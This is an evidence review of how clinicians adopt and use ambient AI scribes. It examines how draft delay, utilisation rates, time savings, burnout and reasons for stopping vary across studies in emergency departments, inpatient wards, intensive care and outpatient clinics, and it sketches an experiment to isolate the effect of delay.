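Quick drafts don't guarantee that emergency doctors will use a scribe. At the Melbourne emergency department studied by Akhlaghi and colleagues, the software wrote a note in about ten seconds, yet only nine of the 40 consultants and 11 of the 23 trainees with access used it during the four-week study. Use was voluntary, and the study didn't examine why the other doctors didn't use it. A ten-second delay is unlikely to be the main reason, though a slower scribe might have had even fewer users, since emergency doctors move quickly between patients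 and are often interrupted.

*AI-Powered Ambient Scribe Technology Experiences Among Emergency Physicians* (Marquis, Kopp and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 14 emergency physicians in the United States who had used a scribe for several months. Ten said documentation was more efficient, and nine said they spent less time on it after their shifts. In written comments, the physicians complained about noise, disorganised histories, wordy drafts and the time spent editing. Nobody complained about waiting for a draft, though the survey doesn't seem to have asked about it directly.

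One of these physicians used to see three or four patients before writing up the notes, but said that with the scribe they could finish each chart in real time. Another used the scribe only for the history, and often chose to dictate a new version based on what it had captured. The second case shows that clinicians can partly return to writing their own notes even when the software is quick.

Hospital ward rounds differ because notes there can already be very late. The junior doctors in *Exploring the Potential of Ambient AI for Inpatient Documentation* said it could be afternoon before they finished writing up the morning round, so nurses and physiotherapists relied on verbal updates. A draft that takes two minutes would be a great improvement on a note that takes four hours, but it could still be a nuisance if the team had to stand by the bed until it appeared. One of the doctors warned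 that slow internet would slow down the round. The doctors had tried the scribe only in simulations, and nobody measured the delay.

Research in intensive care is at an even earlier stage. Jalilian, Manafi and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician Perspectives on Ambient AI Scribes in the Intensive Care Unit*, interviewed 52 clinicians before their units began using a scribe. One expected to follow the discussion without "frantically" jotting down notes, but clinicians may behave differently once they depend on the technology. *Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation*, a 2026 review, describes the evidence from emergency departments as comparatively limited too.

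No study published since 2023 appears to have measured how output delay affects use in emergency departments, on hospital wards or in ordinary clinics. Some studies time the drafts and others record how often clinicians use the scribe, but comparisons between them are unreliable because the products, patients and doctors differ. Even within one company, use can vary for reasons other than delay. At Included Health, clinicians used the same software far less in therapy and psychiatry than in virtual primary care, and a few seconds' difference in speed could hardly explain the gap.

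The evidence so far suggests that many clinicians will stop taking notes even if they have to wait for the draft. Delay may still affect some clinicians, particularly those who rely on their notes during the conversation. Few of these studies involved delays of several minutes, so there is little evidence about drafts that take that long.

### An experiment that would settle the question

A good experiment would vary only the delay. This is hard because software usually writes a live note differently from one based on the whole transcript, so the quality may differ as well. One solution is to have the same software write the note piece by piece in every consultation and vary only the time at which the clinician sees it.

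| Version | When the clinician sees the text |
|---|---|
| Fast live note | About 5 seconds after the software hears the information |
| Slow live note | About 60 seconds after the software hears it |
| Prompt final note | As soon as the recording stops |
| Late final note | 90 seconds after the recording stops |

Each clinician would use all four versions in random order, for two weeks each, because clinicians couldn't form habits if the version changed with every patient. The researchers would ignore data from the first few days of each period, since the Babylon GPs needed time before they began to use the output. They would also include newcomers and reluctant users, whom the Singapore study left out.

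The clinicians would be free to take their own notes or not, unlike at Babylon. The researchers would measure how much clinicians typed or wrote during the visit, how much of the draft reached the signed note and how often clinicians used the scribe. They would ask clinicians who kept their own notes whether they did so as a reminder, to help them think or because they didn't trust the software. Someone who didn't know which version a clinician had used would compare a sample of signed notes with the recordings to see whether a live note helps clinicians catch omissions.

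The researchers would also need to record how difficult each consultation was, for example by counting the patient's problems. If clinicians wrote more of their own notes with the slower versions in both simple and difficult consultations, the delay would be the likely cause. If they wrote more in difficult consultations regardless of the version, difficulty would be the better explanation for what happened at Babylon. The experiment could also show whether delay matters only in difficult consultations.

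A study of whether late notes reduce scribe use would need to be much larger than any of the Babylon studies. If clinicians used the scribe in 70% of visits when notes arrived promptly, detecting a fall to 60% when notes were late would take roughly 350 consultations in each condition, even if every consultation were independent. They aren't independent, because use varies between clinicians. One Babylon GP copied 97% of the text and another 13%. The researchers would therefore need several dozen clinicians, not just more patients for the same five.

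Suppliers could get a cheaper, rougher answer from their own records, which may already show how long each draft took and whether the clinician used it. They could look at times when a busy server delayed every draft, including those for simple visits, and check whether clinicians used the scribe less over the following days. Simply comparing fast and slow drafts would be misleading, because long and complicated consultations tend to produce slower drafts.

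## How much clinicians use scribes and why some stop

Clinicians who have an ambient scribe often leave it switched off. Published figures for utilisation, the share of consultations in which a clinician uses the scribe, range from about 10% to nearly 70%. Much of this variation comes from differences in which clinicians' consultations the researchers counted.

### How far access turns into use

Early users of Nuance's DAX had a median utilisation of 47%, according to *The impact of nuance DAX ambient listening AI documentation* (2024), a study of 99 clinicians in 2022. In *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes: Utilization and Impact on Documentation Time* (2025), Ma, Liang and colleagues followed 45 Stanford physicians for three months and found large differences between them. *Subjective and Objective Impacts of Ambulatory AI Scribes* (2026) covers 310 physicians at the University of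 California, San Francisco (UCSF), all of whom had chosen to use a scribe.

Other figures come from whole organisations. *Enterprise-wide simultaneous deployment of ambient scribe technology* (Wright, Nall and colleagues, 2025) describes how Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville gave more than 2,400 clinicians access on a single day. *Real-world evaluation of an ambient AI scribe in Spanish outpatient care* covers more than 2.3 million recorded consultations. Morse and colleagues report use at Included Health by type of visit.

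| Setting | Period | Utilisation | Consultations counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAX study, US | March to September 2022 | Median of 47% | Those of active participants |
| Stanford | Three-month pilot | 55% | All 17,428 by the 45 physicians |
| UCSF | First half of 2025 | Average of 59% | Those of physicians who chose a scribe |
| Included Health, virtual primary care | Three months after the November 2024 launch | Nearly 70% | All visits of this type |
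| Included Health, urgent care | Same | 40% | All visits of this type |
| Included Health, therapy and psychiatry | Two months after launch | About 10% | All visits of this type |
| Vanderbilt | Last week of March 2025 | 20% | All outpatient and emergency notes |
| Spain | By December 2025 | About 31%, up from 2.7% in September 2024 | All outpatient consultations |

Vanderbilt's figure is lower than UCSF's, but it includes notes by clinicians who never tried the scribe. About half of those with access had used it by the end of March. If these users wrote about half the notes, they used the scribe for roughly 40% of their own. Lobentanzer (2026), in *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems*, describes a similar pattern elsewhere. The share of physicians using a scribe rose from 15% to 50% in eight weeks, but the share of notes that scribes drafted rose only from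 5% to 15%.

*Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, JAMA, April 2026) is the largest study of use and time savings, covering 8,581 clinicians at five American academic health systems. Its "adopters" are the 1,809 clinicians who received a scribe, whether or not they ever used it. Only about 32% of adopters used the scribe in at least half their visits.

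That 32% is a minimum, because some suppliers couldn't provide usage data and the calculation counts none of the 452 adopters affected as frequent users. Among the 1,357 adopters with usage data, 577 (43%) used the scribe at least half the time. If the other 452 all did too, the share of all adopters would be 57%.

### Randomised trials

Clinicians who choose to use a scribe may differ from those who don't, so the best evidence on time savings comes from studies that assign scribes at random. Lukac and colleagues (2025), in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, randomly assigned 238 physicians in 14 specialties at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) to use Microsoft's DAX Copilot, use a competing product called Nabla, or write notes as usual. The trial ran for two months from November 2024.

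Time spent in notes fell by 9.5% with Nabla compared with the usual-care group (margin of error 1.8% to 17.2%). With DAX it fell by 1.7%, which could easily be due to chance. HealthDay's *Background AI scribe can help doctors during patient visits* reports that Nabla users saved 41 seconds and doctors without a scribe saved 18 seconds, so the software accounts for only about 23 seconds of the Nabla users' saving.

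Low use probably diluted the benefit. Physicians used DAX in 33.5% of visits and Nabla in 29.5%, and Lobentanzer reports that roughly 15% of those assigned a scribe never used it. Suppose Nabla had no effect on the visits it didn't record, and that those visits normally took as long to document as the others. The saving in the visits it did record would then be about

9.5% ÷ 0.295 = 32%.

The same calculation for DAX gives only 5%, so low use can't fully explain the small savings. In the preprint *A Randomized-Clinical Trial of Two Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, the difference between Nabla and DAX was at the edge of statistical significance, so the trial doesn't firmly establish that Nabla is the better product.

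A smaller trial at UW Health in Wisconsin gave 66 clinicians a scribe in three randomly ordered waves of 22, with those still waiting as the comparison group. Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* reports that time spent on documentation fell by 0.36 hours a day, or about 22 minutes. That is a more useful reduction than in the UCLA trial, but it would still make room for only one or two more appointments.

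### Consultations timed by observers

The UCLA trial measured time from computer logs, which show when someone is active in the health record. These logs can miss time that a clinician spends waiting for a draft or reading it in another application, which an observer in the room can measure.

Van Linschoten and colleagues studied Dutch GPs who had never used a scribe. The GPs worked as usual for two weeks, practised with the scribe for two weeks and then used it for two more. In the first and last periods, an observer timed their tasks for two full days or three half-days, on the same days of the week.

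Documentation took 42.7 seconds less per consultation, with a margin of error from 31 to 56 seconds. Consultations were about a minute shorter on average, but the margin of error ran from 132 seconds shorter to one second longer, so the study didn't show that they got shorter. The difference in consultation length also shrank when the researchers adjusted for the reason for the visit.

The saving might grow with experience. In an additional analysis, documentation time appeared to fall by about a further second with each consultation, but this could be chance, and the trend couldn't continue for long. The study had no separate group of GPs without a scribe, so other changes between the two periods could have affected the result.

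In Singapore, Tan and colleagues compared 78 consultations with the scribe and 91 without, across seven specialties. Four of the nine clinicians started with the scribe and five without it, which reduces the risk that the order of the sessions affected the result. Documentation time was 15% shorter with the scribe, a difference of about 48 seconds per consultation. The whole cycle for each patient, including preparation and paperwork, took 13.2 minutes with the scribe and 13.7 without it, but that difference could be due to chance.

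The Dutch GPs were new to scribes and the Singapore hospital doctors were experienced users, yet both groups saved around 45 seconds per consultation. Neither study found good evidence that clinicians could see more patients.

### Record logs and differences by specialty

Rotenstein and colleagues compared changes in scribe adopters' time with changes among 6,772 clinicians without a scribe. The comparison group matters because documentation time was rising even without scribes. Before any adjustment, adopters' documentation time fell by about seven minutes per eight hours of scheduled appointments, while the comparison group's rose by about seven.

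After adjustment, access to a scribe reduced documentation time by 16.0 minutes per eight scheduled hours, or about 10%. For a doctor who sees 16 patients in that time, this is one minute per patient. Total time in the health record fell slightly less, by 13.4 minutes, perhaps because clinicians used some of the saved time for messages or test results. Work outside scheduled hours did not clearly change. Clinicians who adopted a scribe saw about one extra patient every two weeks.

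The table shows who saved the most. The percentages compare each group's saving with its documentation time before adoption.

| Adopters | Documentation before, per 8 scheduled hours | Saving | Saving as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary care | 3.02 hours | 26.9 minutes | 15% |
| Medical specialties | 2.62 hours | 12.5 minutes | 8% |
| Surgical specialties | 2.08 hours | 7.0 minutes | 6% |
| Women | 3.09 hours | 19.9 minutes | 11% |
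| Men | 2.11 hours | 10.8 minutes | 9% |
| Used the scribe in at least half of visits | 2.85 hours | 27.3 minutes | 16% |
| Used it less, or use unknown | 2.61 hours | 9.8 minutes | 6% |

Clinicians who spent longest on notes generally saved the most time. This probably explains much of the difference in savings between women and men, since women were already spending almost an hour more on documentation. Surgeons spent less time on notes and also saved a smaller share of that time. Surgical notes may depend more on examination findings and standard text, which a scribe does little to speed up.

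Frequent users saved almost three times as many minutes as the rest. Some clinicians may use the scribe often because it saves them time, so we can't conclude that the others would triple their savings by using it more.

Other log studies mostly found small benefits too. *Use of an AI Scribe and Electronic Health Record Efficiency* (Pearlman, Wan and colleagues, 2025) compared 125 users in Chicago with 478 non-users. Users spent less time in notes, but after-hours documentation, appointment length and the number of visits did not change. After-hours work got worse among the 2022 DAX users. A 180-day study at Atrium Health found no general gain in efficiency (Healthcare IT News, *Ambient AI doesn't improve efficiency across the board, study finds*). Another recent study found a modest saving in documentation time (described in Wong, 2026, *AI scribe use associated with reduced documentation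 time but longer clinical notes*).

### Why a simulation found a saving of 69%

Murray and colleagues found a 69% cut in documentation time with simulated patients in Toronto, about seven times the reduction in the JAMA study.

Partial use explains some of the gap between the Toronto and JAMA results. The Toronto physicians used the scribe in every consultation assigned to it, whereas the JAMA average includes visits without one. If clinicians used a scribe in only 30% of visits and saved 69% in each, their overall saving would be about 21%. Including the wait for the draft would reduce this to about 18%, still well above the JAMA result.

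The Singapore study is a better comparison, because its clinicians used the scribe in every consultation counted as a scribe visit and the researchers included the wait. The clinicians still saved only 15%. Most of the difference therefore seems to come from working with real patients and records. A real note may have to draw on years of history, support a bill or a referral, and stand up to a complaint. Physicians in a simulation don't have to rely on their notes at the next appointment.

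The scribe also had more typing to replace in Toronto than in the Dutch practices, where GPs barely typed during consultations. The simulation is useful evidence of what a scribe can do under favourable conditions, but a clinic would almost certainly save less than 69%.

### Why clinicians value a small saving

Clinicians often report saving much more time than observers measure or logs show. Those who answered Vanderbilt's survey estimated that the scribe saved them six minutes per consultation. Microsoft has advertised a saving of five minutes for DAX Copilot, according to Lobentanzer.

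At UCSF, 86.5% of the physicians surveyed said the scribe had reduced their documentation time. Their answers were not clearly related to the change in documentation time recorded in the logs. A physician whose measured time had not changed still had a 31% predicted chance of saying that the scribe reduced it significantly.

One explanation is that clinicians notice how much effort notes take, as well as how much time. With a scribe, a doctor doesn't have to remember the whole conversation until there is time to write it up. Correcting a draft can also be less tiring than writing one from scratch, as some of the Dutch GPs said, even if it takes almost as long.

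*Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* (2025) surveyed 263 volunteers at six American health systems before they received a scribe and again after 30 days. The share with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8%. On ten-point scales, the mental effort of writing notes improved by 2.64 points and the ability to give patients undivided attention by 2.05. The study had no comparison group, and 179 of the 451 clinicians who enrolled did not complete both surveys. People who disliked the scribe may have been less likely to complete the second.

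The UCLA trial is stronger evidence because it had a control group. Compared with that group, physicians' task load ratings fell by 40 points with DAX and 32 with Nabla on a scale from 0 to 400, though the Nabla result could be due to chance. Burnout scores also improved with both products. DAX did at least as well as Nabla on these measures although it didn't clearly save time, which suggests that the benefit doesn't depend on saving time. However, the physicians knew whether they had a scribe, and volunteers may rate a new tool generously.

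In the Wisconsin trial, work exhaustion fell, but professional fulfilment did not clearly rise. UW Health's *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being* explains that the researchers surveyed each clinician repeatedly, so one unusually good or bad week is less likely to have decided the result. Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time* quotes a researcher on the JAMA study who thinks the time savings are unlikely to fully explain changes in burnout.

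Patients may notice the extra attention too. In Singapore, 27 of the 39 patients surveyed after a consultation with the scribe agreed that their doctor had focused on them more. Dutch patients rated their consultations about the same with and without a scribe, perhaps because their GPs already typed little.

### Reasons for low use and stopping

At Vanderbilt, 1,223 clinicians had used the scribe by the end of March 2025, but 191 of them (16%) had not used it in the previous 30 days. This is only a rough estimate of how many stopped, because some of the 191 may have been on leave or seen few patients.

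Wright and colleagues collected reasons for low use from a survey, direct feedback and visits to clinics. Cresswell collected others through interviews in the English pilot. Neither study counted how many people stopped for each reason, so any ranking is approximate. The table lists first the reasons that clinicians gave in several settings and linked most directly to using the scribe less.

| Reason | Where it appears |
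|---|---|
| Too much editing | Longer than the usual way of working for some Vanderbilt clinicians; offset the time saved in England |
| Errors and missing information | Vanderbilt and England; Dutch GPs adjusted nearly every summary |
| Style or templates that are hard to change | Vanderbilt and England |
| Existing habits that already work well | Vanderbilt and England |
| Visits that don't suit a scribe | Complex patients at Vanderbilt; low use in therapy and psychiatry at Included Health |
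| Missing functions, the wrong device or poor EHR integration | England; Vanderbilt's tool did not run on Android phones |
| Forgetting to switch it on | Several Dutch GPs |
| Concerns about recording | Patients and clinicians at Vanderbilt |

The first three reasons overlap because users have to correct errors and also have to rewrite paragraphs in the wrong style if they can't change the template. In England, both clinicians and medical secretaries did this work, so a study that times only doctors would miss the secretaries' share. One secretary said that there could be 50 types of referral form, and wanted software that would summarise the notes and fill in the right one.

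None of the pilot's participants supported a full roll-out of the integrated scribe at that stage. One English GP said, "This software made my life harder rather than easier," but still expected the technology to improve. At one of the four sites, the researchers could not make follow-up observations because staff weren't using the scribe regularly. However, the pilot was small. The follow-up interviews also took place only about a month after people started, so some of the problems may have come from learning and setting up a new system.

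Note-writing habits that already work well are a more lasting obstacle. Some Vanderbilt clinicians wrote notes by copying the previous one forward and updating it, which the scribe didn't support. English GPs could already type a usable note in a couple of lines, so they had little reason to change. In the UCSF logs, physicians who were already quick at documentation saved little time, which supports the GPs' judgement. Low use may be a sensible choice for these clinicians, and more training might not change it.

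The same clinician can also find a scribe useful for some visits and a nuisance for others. Vanderbilt clinicians preferred it for patients with a single problem. Some of the Dutch GPs found it most useful for long, complicated consultations, while others found it most useful for short, simple ones. Utilisation of 50% could therefore mean that a clinician has learned which visits suit the scribe.

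EHR integration doesn't seem to save much time. In the Dutch study, the integrated version saved 4.4 seconds more than the version that required copying and pasting, with a margin of error from 33 seconds more to 26 seconds less. Only two of the twelve GPs had the integrated version, so the comparison is weak. GPs without it said they sometimes forgot to start the scribe, especially in urgent or complex cases. Integration might therefore help more by making the scribe harder to forget than by removing the need to copy and paste.

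Moving to an integrated product may increase use among people who dislike copying, but may reduce it among those who prefer a stand-alone tool because they can adjust its templates, as some staff did in the English pilot.

Patient refusal ranks last because few clinicians gave it as a reason for low use. Studies that count only recorded consultations can't show how often patients refuse. Refusal could become more common if campaigns against scribes succeed. On 4 December 2026, the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, a think tank, published Pettigrew and Longhurst's *Patients should say no to AI "scribes" in Canadian health care*.

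### Whether delay is among the reasons

Delay isn't on Vanderbilt's list, even though drafts there took minutes to arrive, compared with the 10 to 60 seconds typical of other products. Clinicians complained about the time they spent editing, but apparently not about the wait. This is evidence against delay as a main cause of low use, but Wright and colleagues don't say whether anyone asked about delay, and their survey went only to people who had used the scribe.

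Vanderbilt's help desk received just 34 requests about the scribe in the study period. Most concerned access, generating notes, settings or training. Requests about generating notes might have concerned late or missing drafts, but the paper doesn't break them down further. Clinicians who found the drafts too slow may not have contacted the help desk.

In England, interviewers asked staff open questions about challenges, so staff could have mentioned slow drafts. Slow drafts were not among the main reasons staff gave for stopping, though a few stopped after technical problems, which might include delays. The Dutch GPs mentioned waiting at particular moments in the consultation, but not as a reason for stopping.

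The large American studies don't establish whether output delay affects how much clinicians use scribes. The JAMA study didn't collect clinicians' reasons for using the scribe or leaving it off. The UCSF survey asked whether the scribe changed documentation time, but didn't separate waiting from reading and editing.

The 2022 DAX study may be the best indication that clinicians will put up with a long delay. Nuance's staff were still checking drafts around then, and the check could take hours. The 2022 users may have waited that long, yet they used the scribe for about the same share of their consultations as many users of much faster products do now. The comparison is rough, because the 2022 users had signed up for the service and the human check may have made their drafts more accurate.

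### Volunteers and heavy users

Most of these studies are about clinicians who wanted a scribe. The UCLA researchers recruited physicians through department emails and recommendations from leaders. At four of the five health systems in the JAMA study, clinicians opted in. The Dutch GPs also volunteered, and they were relatively young and confident with computers. The results may be too optimistic for clinicians who receive a scribe because their employer bought one.

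Selecting frequent users can exaggerate the benefit further. *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes*, a rapid review, describes a study in which 19 clinicians who used DAX in more than 60% of visits saved 28.8% of their documentation time, or 1.8 minutes per visit. In a larger study in the same review, covering 3,442 physicians, time in notes fell from 5.3 to 4.8 minutes for scribe users and from 5.0 to 4.7 for non-users. Scribe users' time therefore fell by only 12 seconds more than non-users' time.

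Survey results may also be unrepresentative because few clinicians responded. At Included Health, more than 540 clinicians had used the scribe, but the finding that 94% felt less mental strain comes from only about 67 responses. All the researchers worked for the company. *Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes Generated* (Sanmark, Vartiainen and colleagues, 2026) reports editing data from 1,295 clinicians in a European health system but survey answers from only 177, all of whom had completed the full introduction to the tool. At Vanderbilt, 91% of respondents said they would be disappointed to lose the scribe, but only 22% of the clinicians sent the survey answered it.

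Even a clinician who uses a scribe regularly may choose it for the easier visits. In *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, doctors at Stanford's emergency department decided case by case whether to switch the scribe on. If they left it off for confused patients or noisy rooms, the visits with a scribe would have been quicker to document even without one. Researchers can adjust for how ill a patient was, but they rarely have a record of why the doctor left the scribe off.
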